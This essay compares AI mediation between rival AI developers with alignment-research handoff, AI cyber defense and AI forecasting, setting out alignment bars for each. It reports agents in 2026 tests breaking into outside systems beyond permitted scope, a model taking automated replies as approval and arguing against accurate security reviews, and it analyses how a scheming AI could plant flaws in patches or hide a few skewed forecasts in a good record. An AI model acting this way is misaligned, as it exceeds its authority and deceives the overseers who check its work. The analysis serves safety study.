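- They are corrigible, which means that they let people change them or shut them down through an official process.
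- They genuinely try to do good work on open-ended questions, even when nobody can check the answers.
- Their research ability and judgment are about as good as those of top human safety experts.
- They stay this way through a vast amount of work, perhaps with thousands of copies running at 50 times human speed for months.

Redwood Research admits that nobody knows exactly what level would be enough. It calls a rushed handoff hugely risky and would much rather have more time. Without it, Redwood favors handing over to AI systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme.

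These conditions would be hard to test for. If researchers had ruled out scheming in some other way, they could keep the known solution to a problem in a field such as string theory out of an AI's training data, then see how well the AI worked on that problem over a long project. But checking several years' worth of conceptual work might take people many months or years. A trial also couldn't safely include the riskiest parts of the job, such as building a more capable AI.

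An AI mediator needs to meet fewer of these conditions than an AI that does alignment research. The parties can erase its memory after each negotiation, so it doesn't have to remain stable through decades of work. It doesn't design its successor, and people decide whether to sign each agreement. But it must not scheme, and it must try to be fair even when nobody can check.

Corrigibility is harder to arrange for a mediator than for a research AI. A company that notices a fault in its research AI can correct it the same day. If one party could change the mediator on its own, the other would have good reason to stop using it. So the parties would have to approve every correction together and perhaps audit the model again, and a fault they both knew about could stay in place for weeks.

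A full handoff would also include some diplomacy. Redwood Research suggests that the AI systems could gain time for safety work by coordinating with foreign rivals, sabotaging them or lobbying governments. A company ready for a full handoff would trust its AI to negotiate for it, so the handoff must require at least as much alignment as an AI delegate does. The company's trust wouldn't give a rival a reason to accept the same AI as a mediator.

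### Using AI researchers before anyone understands alignment

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman argues that a company can probably use early AI researchers safely without a deep understanding of alignment. Under his proposal, the company trains a model as well as it can, then audits it with many largely independent methods. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the company looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Once the model passes, the company uses it but keeps monitoring it, and returns to training if new warning signs appear.

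The plan relies on the company reaching a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts, and on such a model very likely being aligned. Bowman thinks that about half a dozen good methods would be enough for AI systems near human level, because no such system could evade all of them at once. He expects the plan to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people.

Repeated training attempts can undermine the audits. Suppose the audits together miss 1 percent of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of attempts produce an aligned model, only about 1 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in fifty does, about a third of those that pass are misaligned. The audits are equally accurate in both cases, so a company can't tell how likely a passing model is to be misaligned without some idea of how often its training works.

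Audits may also miss dangers nobody expected. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the behavior behind the July break-in and found that current alignment tests don't cover most of it.

I think Bowman's plan is more convincing for a research assistant than for a mediator. A company can read everything its research AI writes and retrain it as soon as it sees signs of a problem. Rivals can audit a mediator before the talks, but monitoring it during the talks is much harder, because anyone who reads its conversations will learn what each side told it in confidence.

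### Where mediation is harder

The formula for the alignment bar, B / (B + (1 − c)L), combines these differences. The figures below are invented, and B, the value of a success, is 1 for every task.

| Task | Cost of a missed failure | Failures caught in time | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant whose work people check | 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 11 |
| Mediator | 100 | 50% | 1 in 51 |
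| Handoff of alignment research | 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 901 |

Even if a successful handoff were worth ten times as much as a successful deal, its highest acceptable failure rate would be 1 in 91, which is still lower than the mediator's.

Mediation is therefore probably harder to entrust to an AI than alignment research that people can check by experiment, because people are less able to check a mediator's output and rivals have to trust the same system. Mediation doesn't clearly need more skill, and an unnoticed failure in it would probably do less lasting damage. Conceptual alignment research is more like mediation because its output is also hard to check, but a company can still decide on its own to use an AI for it.

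Mediation needs less skill than handing alignment research to AI, and a failure is less likely to spread to later AI systems. The AI's work is difficult to check in both cases, though the parties to a deal at least read each proposal before they act on it. Mediation is harder only in terms of who has to trust the AI.

The ranking could change if people learned to test mediators better. With the invented figures, a mediator would need the same level of alignment as the research assistant if checks caught nine in ten of its failures.

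## Cyber defense compared with mediation

People can test a software repair much more thoroughly than a mediated agreement. But an AI that defends a running network needs powers that a mediator doesn't need, and in 2026 several AI agents in security tests went beyond the limits people had set for them.

### From a flaw to a repair

In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The organizers planted flaws in copies of real programs. One flaw, in a library for unpacking compressed archives, let an attacker build an archive that put files outside the folder the user had chosen.

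An AI that claims to have found this flaw first has to build such an archive. Anyone can unpack it and see where the files land, so false alarms are easy to dismiss. The AI then writes a patch, which is a change to the code that should remove the flaw. Rebuilding the program catches patches that don't compile. Unpacking the hostile archive again shows whether the patch stops that attack, although a slightly different archive might still get through. The library's existing tests then show whether ordinary archives still unpack properly, but they only catch a patch that breaks a feature if someone has written a test for that feature.

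Finally, a person reads the patch. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written patch for this flaw that turned relative links into absolute ones. A relative link gives its target's location starting from the link's own folder, while an absolute link gives the full path, so if the user later moved the unpacked folder, the links would still point to the old place. To fix the flaw, the patch only needed to check where each link led. The existing tests didn't cover this change.

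Mistakes like this were common. Zhang and colleagues gave two fairly simple AI agents the competition's 63 planted flaws, with a working trigger for each. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. Others fixed a flaw in one place but left it in another. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model, so today's error rates are probably lower. Running the agents cost about $340 in total, while the human review took two person-weeks.

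The competitors' own systems varied widely in how often their patches were correct. The winner, Team Atlanta, got 83.8 percent of its patches right, but two other finalists got fewer than a third right. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several triggers, run the patched program on random inputs or have a model criticize the patch before submission. The organizers also tested each patch against every trigger that any team had found, including triggers that the system that wrote the patch had never seen.

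### What a patch could still hide

A dishonest author can write a patch that repairs a real flaw and adds a new one. The input that triggered the old flaw no longer works and the existing tests pass, but neither check reveals the new flaw. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) describes a similar attempt by a contributor known as "Jia Tan" to plant a secret way into XZ Utils, a tool in several versions of the Linux operating system. A scheming AI might try the same thing, and it could write far more patches than one person.

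Short patches leave less room for this. In DARPA's final, four teams produced one-line patches, while one successful patch ran to more than 300 lines. A maintainer can ask for the smallest change that removes the flaw and be suspicious of anything extra. Asking a mediator for the shortest proposal would hardly help, because even one as short as "60 for A and 40 for B" can hide a bias that neither party can see.

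An AI could also find a flaw and not report it. That is hard to notice at the time, but the flaw stays in the code, where someone else may find it. VulnCheck, a security company, examined flaws that Anthropic's AI had found and counted 18 that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Defenders can also plant flaws, as DARPA did, and see how many the AI reports. When a mediator falsely says that no deal exists, the evidence against that claim is in the parties' secret limits, which nobody else can search.

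### What AI defenders have achieved

In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven AI systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. The finalists took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later reported 25.

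By 2026, AI companies were giving defenders models that were too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April with Claude Mythos Preview. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

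By May 22, the model had reported 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. Anthropic says that 90.6 percent of those were real and 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. These checks are good evidence that the reports were useful, but they don't cover flaws the model missed or didn't report.

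Repairs came much more slowly. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, 75 had been patched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that, on the same date, 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws of all severities had been patched.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls this suspicious and criticizes Anthropic for asking people to trust its figures without the details. Anthropic's explanation is that it had only recently reported many of the flaws, that some patches go uncounted and that maintainers are overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of patches later rose to 421 on the version of the dashboard that VulnCheck examined.

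OpenAI's program tries to deliver fixes along with the reports. By November 2026, *Daybreak* listed 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects. It also listed 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, or 69 percent. Maintainers may not have reached the rest yet, so those patches weren't necessarily bad. Human experts check the findings, and the maintainers decide which patches to use.

Human review is therefore both the most useful check on patches and the slowest, so there will be pressure to skip it. Skipping it would raise the alignment bar, which can be calculated with the same formula as before. Suppose an unnoticed bad patch does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good. If automatic checks and human reviewers together catch 95 percent of bad patches, the AI can get at most one patch in six wrong. If automatic checks alone catch 60 percent, it can get at most one in 41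 wrong, which is nearly as strict as the limit of one in 51 for the invented mediator in the comparison with alignment research.

### When the defender acts

An AI can write patches on an isolated computer, using only a copy of the code. The owner of a hospital network may also want it to watch the traffic, cut off infected machines and change passwords. An attack can spread in minutes, so the AI would have to take some of these actions before anyone could review them.

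Checking the output and limiting access are therefore separate protections. Better checks increase c, the share of failures that people catch in time, while tighter limits on access reduce L, the harm done by a failure they miss. A defender that can only disconnect one laptop at a time may cause some annoyance if it fails, but one that has the administrator's password could shut down the hospital.

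Suppose people catch half of a live defender's failures in time. If a missed failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good, the AI can fail at most once in 501 tries, on average, without doing more harm than good. If the owner limits its access so that a missed failure does only 50 times as much harm, it can fail once in 26. On these made-up figures, a live defender with few restrictions would need to be far more reliable than the mediator, while a tightly restricted one could be less reliable.

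In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though they had no permission to enter outside systems. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during its own tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Someone had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet.

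The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents in one of its own security tests had taken sustained action against real people and organizations. Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. OpenAI says the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. But AISI had also given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and this let them reach systems well beyond the permitted targets.

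In September, AISI reported on a simulation built to study this behavior. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. The attacks touched no real systems, and GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

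Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Requiring an AI defender to ask first therefore does little unless a person is there to answer. Help Net Security also reports that the model deceived simulated software developers, including by arguing against accurate security reviews. Human review is a weaker check on a model that will try to mislead the reviewer.

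The same model looked better in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior.

Both results could be right, because a model may behave better in routine coding and worse when it has a hacking goal and an obvious forbidden way to reach it. If so, whether the new model is safer depends on how often its users put it in the second situation. That situation would come up more often in cyber defense than in most jobs, so AISI's result is more relevant here, although the filters would normally be on.

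OpenAI later shelved the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to this kind of behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says it released this model with stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. Those safeguards mainly address misuse by people, whereas the behavior in AISI's simulation came from the model itself.

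Limits on access also become harder to enforce as models get better at breaking into systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with modern defenses. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

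The network had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that they could break into any well-defended company. It is still a good reason for an owner not to rely on a single barrier to contain an AI defender this skilled.

### A mediator needs less access

A mediator between two AI developers needs to read what they write and return a page of terms. The companies can run it on a computer with no internet connection, give it no tools or passwords and erase its memory after the talks. The agents in the 2026 incidents could reach outside systems, which a mediator doesn't need to do. It would still hold both companies' secrets, but its only direct way to send them anywhere would be in its messages to the two companies.

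These limits would prevent most of what went wrong in 2026, but the mediator would still have considerable influence. Suppose it proposes a three-month pause that exempts "safety research", worded loosely enough to let one company continue most of its training. Once both companies sign, they apply the terms to thousands of employees and a great many computer chips. They carry out the mediator's mistake with their own access, so the mediator doesn't need access to a data center. The deception in AISI's simulation also shows that an AI can get people to do things for it by writing to them.

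So limiting access is much easier for a mediator than for a live defender, but it removes less of the danger. Mediation does allow more time to check the AI's work. Negotiators can spend three weeks reviewing a proposal with their lawyers, while a defender who takes that long to decide whether to cut off an infected machine has probably lost the network. This advantage would disappear if the same AI also monitored the agreement from inside the data centers, since it would then need access much like a cyber defender's.

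### Whose trust a defender needs

An organization can choose an AI defender by itself, but two rivals would have to agree on an AI mediator. After the July break-in, Hugging Face wanted an AI to help analyze the attack, but the safeguards on leading American models hindered this. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face didn't have to ask OpenAI, the US government or the Chinese government whether they trusted the model.

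The supplier also has to trust the organization using the model, because a model that finds flaws can help exploit them. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved defenders (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). This vetting checks people and doesn't show whether the model will stay within its limits.

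Rivals have no say in this work, though they may have reason to worry about it. If an American company finds a serious flaw in an operating system that Chinese ministries also use, it knows a way into their computers until they install a patch. The ministries may suspect that the American government knows it too. When Anthropic published its May figures, it had 827 confirmed flaws waiting for disclosure. In April, it had written that such cyber capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which would do little to reassure Beijing about a defensive program.

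Anthropic has published cryptographic fingerprints of some flaws that it can't safely describe yet, so it can later prove that it knew about them. But a rival can't tell from a fingerprint whether anyone used the flaw in the meantime.

A rival can accept an AI's software patches more easily than its mediation. When an American AI repairs the Linux kernel, a Chinese engineer can read the change, test it and install it without trusting the AI or its developer. The engineer might miss something hidden in the patch but, unlike the parties to a mediation, doesn't have to reveal secrets to benefit.

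## Forecasting compared with mediation

People can check an AI's forecasts by waiting to see what happens. If an AI gives a law a 70 percent chance of passing by June, everyone will know in June whether it passed. One result is weak evidence, because an event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten, but several hundred results show fairly well how accurate the AI is. A mediator can't build a record like this, because nobody finds out afterwards what the fairest deal would have been.

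### Why honest forecasts score best

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast that a law will pass scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25 every time.

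Let p be the true chance of the event and q the forecast. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part, p(1 − p), depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The second part, (q − p)², is zero when the forecast equals the true chance and grows as the two move apart. Forecasters who want the best score should therefore report the probability they believe. If an event has a 10 percent chance, a forecaster who answers 10 percent can expect a score of 0.09, and one who answers 30 percent can expect 0.13.

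This gives developers a better training target than they have for mediation. Rewarding a mediator for signed deals teaches it to favor agreement, but training an AI on its Brier score gives it no incentive, on most questions, to skew its forecasts in either direction. It does have an incentive if it also cares about something besides its score, such as whether a government signs a treaty.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

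On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, and that summer's questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state would restrict data centers. AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

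The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing startups, compares such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AIs. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AIs by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

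The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026 its organizers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave p = 0.41, so there was no real evidence of a difference.

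Half of each ForecastBench score comes from questions about statistics such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. By August it had 76.6 points on those questions, and the superforecasters had 75.6. Always answering 50 percent earns 50 points, and perfect forecasts earn 100.

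But the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing a fixed human result with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

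On the market questions, forecasters also see the market's own price from ten days before their answers are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none demonstrably beat it. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of systems like Cassi's, scored 68.1 with the price. Without it they scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50 percent. A government that wanted a forecast about a secret negotiation would have no market price to give the AI.

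### What a good record can hide

Suppose a government gains 1 if it signs a pause in AI training and its rival complies, and loses 4 if the rival cheats. It should sign if the chance of cheating is below 20 percent. The true chance is 10 percent, but an AI trying to prevent the pause reports 30 percent, so the government wrongly turns down the deal.

Now say that this AI has answered 500 questions. It was honest on 495 and answered 30 percent instead of 10 on the five that would decide something important. Each false answer adds (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 to its expected score, so its average over all 500 questions gets worse by

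5 × 0.04 / 500 = 0.0004.

If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, chance moves the average over 500 questions by about 0.2 / √500 ≈ 0.009, more than 20 times as much as the lies do. An auditor would need about two million questions, with the same share of lies, to have an 80 percent chance of catching the lies with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

Knowing which five answers to suspect wouldn't help much either. If each event really had a 10 percent chance, there would be a 59 percent chance that none of the five happened. If each had a 30 percent chance, there would be a 17 percent chance. So even if none happened, the evidence would favor the 10 percent figure by only about 3.5 to one.

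Steady bias is much easier to find. Suppose an AI adds ten percentage points to every forecast, for events that have about a 20 percent chance of happening. The auditor can compare the AI's average forecast with how often the events happened, and would need about 125 questions to detect the bias. Detecting a steady tilt in a mediator takes fewer cases, 71 deals, but forecasting questions are far easier to collect. Metaculus scored AI systems on 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament alone.

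A short track record can still give a false picture of a forecaster's skill. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24 percent of 50-question tournaments.

The government could also compare several forecasters before it decides. If four systems put the chance of cheating near 10 percent and a fifth puts it at 30 percent, officials can ask why before the outcome is known. The fifth forecast may account for evidence that the others left out, and systems built on the same model could all make the same error. But this check works on a single question, no matter how good the AI's past record is.

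### The forecasts a government most wants

The contests mostly use questions that resolve within months. The Cup's horizon is four months, and according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, most of the ForecastBench questions that have resolved are short-range. A government deciding on a treaty might want to know whether it will still hold in ten years, or whether it will make a catastrophe less likely by 2050.

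Those answers come too late to help. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI whether Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The AI answered 7 percent after five minutes, but the result won't be known for 14 years. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast long-term dangers, including nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 near-term questions by mid-2025.

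A treaty on AI would also depend on how fast AI improves, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this every year. They usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may work poorly for a technology that keeps surpassing its past performance. Some experts instead attribute the underestimates to one large mistake that affects many related questions. Under either explanation, an AI's good record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence about its forecasts of AI.

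**Conditional forecasts** cause a different problem because some of them can never be scored. Before signing an agreement, a government wants to know how likely its rival is to cheat if the government signs, and what will happen if the government refuses. It can only do one of these, so there will be no outcome to compare with the other forecast.

An AI could exploit this. Suppose it tells the government that the rival is 60 percent likely to cheat on a pause, and the government refuses to sign. Nobody then learns whether the forecast was accurate. If the AI had said 5 percent and the government had signed, any cheating would have damaged the AI's record. An AI that wants to stop a treaty is therefore less likely to be exposed than one that wants to promote a bad treaty.

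In theory, the government could leave a small part of the decision to chance, so that the AI could never be sure of escaping the test. But I doubt that any government would sign a treaty because of a random draw.

AI systems also seem to be worse at these questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, they did significantly worse on questions with conditions than on questions without them in a test about a year before the article, and experts thought in November 2026 that AI still trailed the top superforecasters. Even an accurate answer can mislead. If governments mostly sign treaties with rivals they already get along with, the AI may correctly predict less conflict after signing, even though the treaty itself prevents none.

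Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study forecasts of a decision's effects. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This should show how much harder these forecasts are for AI than ordinary ones, but only in a game much simpler than the real world, where a treaty has to last.

**Some forecasts change what they predict.** Suppose an AI gives a 20 percent chance that a rival will break a pause in AI training. A government sees the forecast and stays calm, and the rival's chance of breaking the pause is then 20 percent. If the AI had given 95 percent, the government would have prepared to restart its own training, and the rival would have noticed and been 95 percent likely to restart first.

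Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has a better expected Brier score (lower is better). It scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, compared with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first, because the collapse of the pause is easier to predict than its survival. An AI that cared only about its score and understood its own influence would have a reason to give the alarming forecast. The probability it reported would be true, but reporting it would help cause the outcome the government feared.

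A useful warning can instead worsen the AI's score. If the AI gives an 80 percent chance of cheating and the government responds with inspections that prevent it, the AI scores 0.64, far worse than if it had answered 50 percent. Developers could avoid both problems by scoring only forecasts that stay sealed until the event, but governments ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

### The part of mediation that people can score

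A mediator has to make forecasts too. Before it proposes a three-month pause, it should roughly estimate how likely each company is to accept, and to comply after signing. The companies could have it write these probabilities into an encrypted record before each proposal and score them later. If they kept refusing proposals that it had given a 90 percent chance of acceptance, they would know it was misjudging what they would accept.

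The record has to stay sealed during the talks. If the leader learned that the mediator thought there was a 95 percent chance the challenger would accept two months, it would have a good estimate of the challenger's limit.

Forecasts about compliance take longer to score, but the companies could split them into questions that can be scored sooner. During a three-month pause, the mediator could forecast each week whether each of ten data centers will pass inspection. That would produce about 130 scored forecasts from a single agreement, though the outcomes would be quite correlated, since a company that cheats in one data center may well cheat in others.

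These scores would measure how well the mediator understands the companies, but a mediator can understand both perfectly and still favor one. In the dispute over 100 units, a biased mediator can propose 60 for A instead of 55 and correctly predict that both will sign. Accurate forecasts could help it find the most one-sided deal that B would accept. Because AI can be very persuasive, the mediator could also make its forecast come true by arguing harder for the proposal.

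The parties could trust the mediator with less if they gave some of this work to their own forecasters. The mediator would propose terms, and each side would ask its forecaster whether the rival was likely to keep them.

### Each side can choose its own forecaster

A government can use an AI forecaster without its rival's permission. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting startup, has worked for the British government. A founder of Preseen, another startup, worries that Russia or China may have better systems. Such systems might prepare either country better for talks, but British officials would not have to trust those systems or give them any information.

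Second opinions are also cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch, a third startup, costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government could put the same question to several systems in different wordings. Its questions might still reveal its plans to the companies that run those systems, so it would probably want a system on its own computers for the most sensitive questions.

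Under the formula for the alignment bar, how often a forecasting AI can fail depends heavily on the type of question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unnoticed failure in a routine forecast does 20 times as much harm as a success does good, and that people catch 90 percent of failures in time. The AI can fail up to once in three tries. For a treaty forecast that nobody can score, say that the harm is 100 times the benefit and people catch 20 percent of failures. The limit is then one in 81, which is stricter than the one in 51 for the invented mediator. If comparing several independent forecasters raised the share caught to half, the limit for the treaty forecast would also be one in 51.

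That comparison depends on the forecasters being independent. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes "ambient superforecasting", which would let anyone get a superforecaster-quality estimate as easily as they now search the web. This could help small governments that can't afford experts. But if most governments came to rely on the same service, a bias in a few decisive answers would affect all of them, and they wouldn't find it by comparing estimates because they would all have the same ones.

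## The case for and against mediation as an early target

People who call mediation an early target may mean any of three decisions. Researchers could build AI mediators now and test them on invented disputes. People could use them in real but low-stakes disputes, such as those over a refund or a shared budget. Or rival powers could rely on a mediator to help settle how fast they develop AI. It can make sense to build mediators without relying on them, since a failure in the laboratory only wastes some money. A mediator that fails between rival powers could do far more harm than the deal was worth.

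### The case for starting early

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes a general argument for bringing certain uses of AI forward. It recommends tools that help people see what is coming, such as forecasting systems; tools that help them agree, such as automated negotiation; and tools for particular dangers, such as automated alignment research. Forethought therefore treats mediation as something to develop alongside the other tasks.

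The argument starts from the premise that the market will produce most valuable tools soon after they become possible, so nobody could bring one forward by decades. For a fashionable or obviously profitable tool, the gain may be only weeks or months. But when AI is improving quickly, models can become much more capable in a few months, and getting a tool that much sooner can determine whether it arrives before or after the danger it is supposed to reduce.

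Suppose that AI able to do most AI research by itself will arrive in about 24 months, and an AI mediator good enough for talks about slowing that research will arrive in about 27 months. If each estimate has a standard deviation of six months and the errors are independent, the mediator has a 36 percent chance of coming first. Speeding it up by six months raises the chance to 64 percent. If the mediator were three years behind, the same six months would make practically no difference. The case for targeting mediation early is therefore strongest when either system could plausibly come first, and nobody knows whether that is true of mediation.

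Forethought expects the market to be slowest to develop tools that earn little, are hard to imagine in advance or depend on something besides better AI. Mediation between governments fits all three descriptions. Businesses will pay for faster contract talks, but each will usually pay more for a delegate that wins it better terms than for a mediator that treats both sides alike. International diplomacy has few customers, and most people who would benefit from a pause in AI training would never pay for the mediator that arranged it. Private investors will probably fund good delegates and leave neutral mediators to philanthropists and governments.

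A funder could pay for datasets, software that makes a model better at a particular job, or benchmarks for negotiation tools. It could also try to make people more willing to use the tools. Forethought admits that the next generation of models may make some of this work obsolete, though the work could still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period. A good test for favoritism should remain useful after any particular mediator is replaced. Funders can start this work without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires broad agreement.

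Supporters of early work also point out that trust takes a long time to build. People want to see a mediator handle many disputes before they depend on it, and institutions need time to decide how to use its proposals. A team that waits until the models are good enough could then lose years to these steps.

Some supporters go further and think better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to very capable AI. Without it, competition pushes each developer to move faster than any of them would choose. This is a strong reason to want agreements but a weaker one to want AI mediators, since people have negotiated many agreements without them.

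### Cartels and coups

A mediator serves the parties to a negotiation, and some agreements benefit the parties at everyone else's expense. Two companies could use a confidential mediator to find a price at which both would stop competing. A mediator could also help officers plot a coup. An officer might be willing to join if seven others did, but can't ask them without risking arrest. An AI mediator could ask everyone in confidence and reveal the answers only if enough said yes.

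Even a pause in AI training looks a little like a cartel, because competitors agree to do less than they otherwise would. Unlike a cartel, the pause is supposed to benefit the public, but the companies are not the right judges of whether it does.

Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small groups gain and keep power. It also warns that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock in humanity's choices before people are wise enough to make them. The second concern applies more to an AI that enforces agreements than to a mediator.

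One reply is that the rest of society could use the same tools to organize against cartels and plotters. This assumes that ordinary people get good mediators about as early as conspirators do, but wealthy organizations usually get expensive technology first. Another reply is that someone will build these tools anyway. If so, careful people should try to influence the design, but they have less reason to hurry, because hurrying could also make the misuse happen sooner.

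A more convincing reply is that developers can make mediators less useful to conspirators. Rivals need to hide their bargaining limits from each other, but often not the finished agreement. A mediator could refuse to release any terms that the parties won't publish or show to a regulator. Two AI companies could accept this condition for a pause, while a cartel or a coup would fail if outsiders knew about it. This would exclude some good uses, since peace talks sometimes have to stay secret for months. Anyone running an open-weight model could also remove the condition.

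### Other reasons to hold back

If AI mediation became common, a misaligned AI would have more opportunities to influence important decisions, and so would anyone who manipulated the mediator. Governments can use their own AI advisers, so refusing to build mediators wouldn't keep AI out of negotiations, but a popular mediator would concentrate the risk in one system.

Suppose 20 pairs of rivals each use a different mediator, and each mediator has a 2 percent chance of a hidden flaw that spoils the deal. There is a 33 percent chance that at least one deal is bad, but almost no chance that most of them are. If all 20 pairs use the same model, there is a 2 percent chance that every deal is bad. Using several models avoids this shared risk but requires more audits.

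Parties who are good at hard bargaining may refuse a fair mediator. Take A and B again, who are dividing 100 units and will accept at least 30 and 20. Suppose A expects to get 70 when direct talks succeed, but they fail one time in four and leave A with the equivalent of 30. On average A gets

0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60.

A mediator that splits the surplus evenly would give A only 55, so A prefers to bargain directly. A would prefer mediation if direct talks failed more than 37.5% of the time.

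The mediator could attract A by using a different standard. B gets only 27.5 on average from direct talks, so a 65–35 split would leave both better off than bargaining. But that would preserve A's advantage, and the two might bargain as hard over the standard as they would over the 100 units. An AI developer that is well ahead of its rivals is in much the same position as A.

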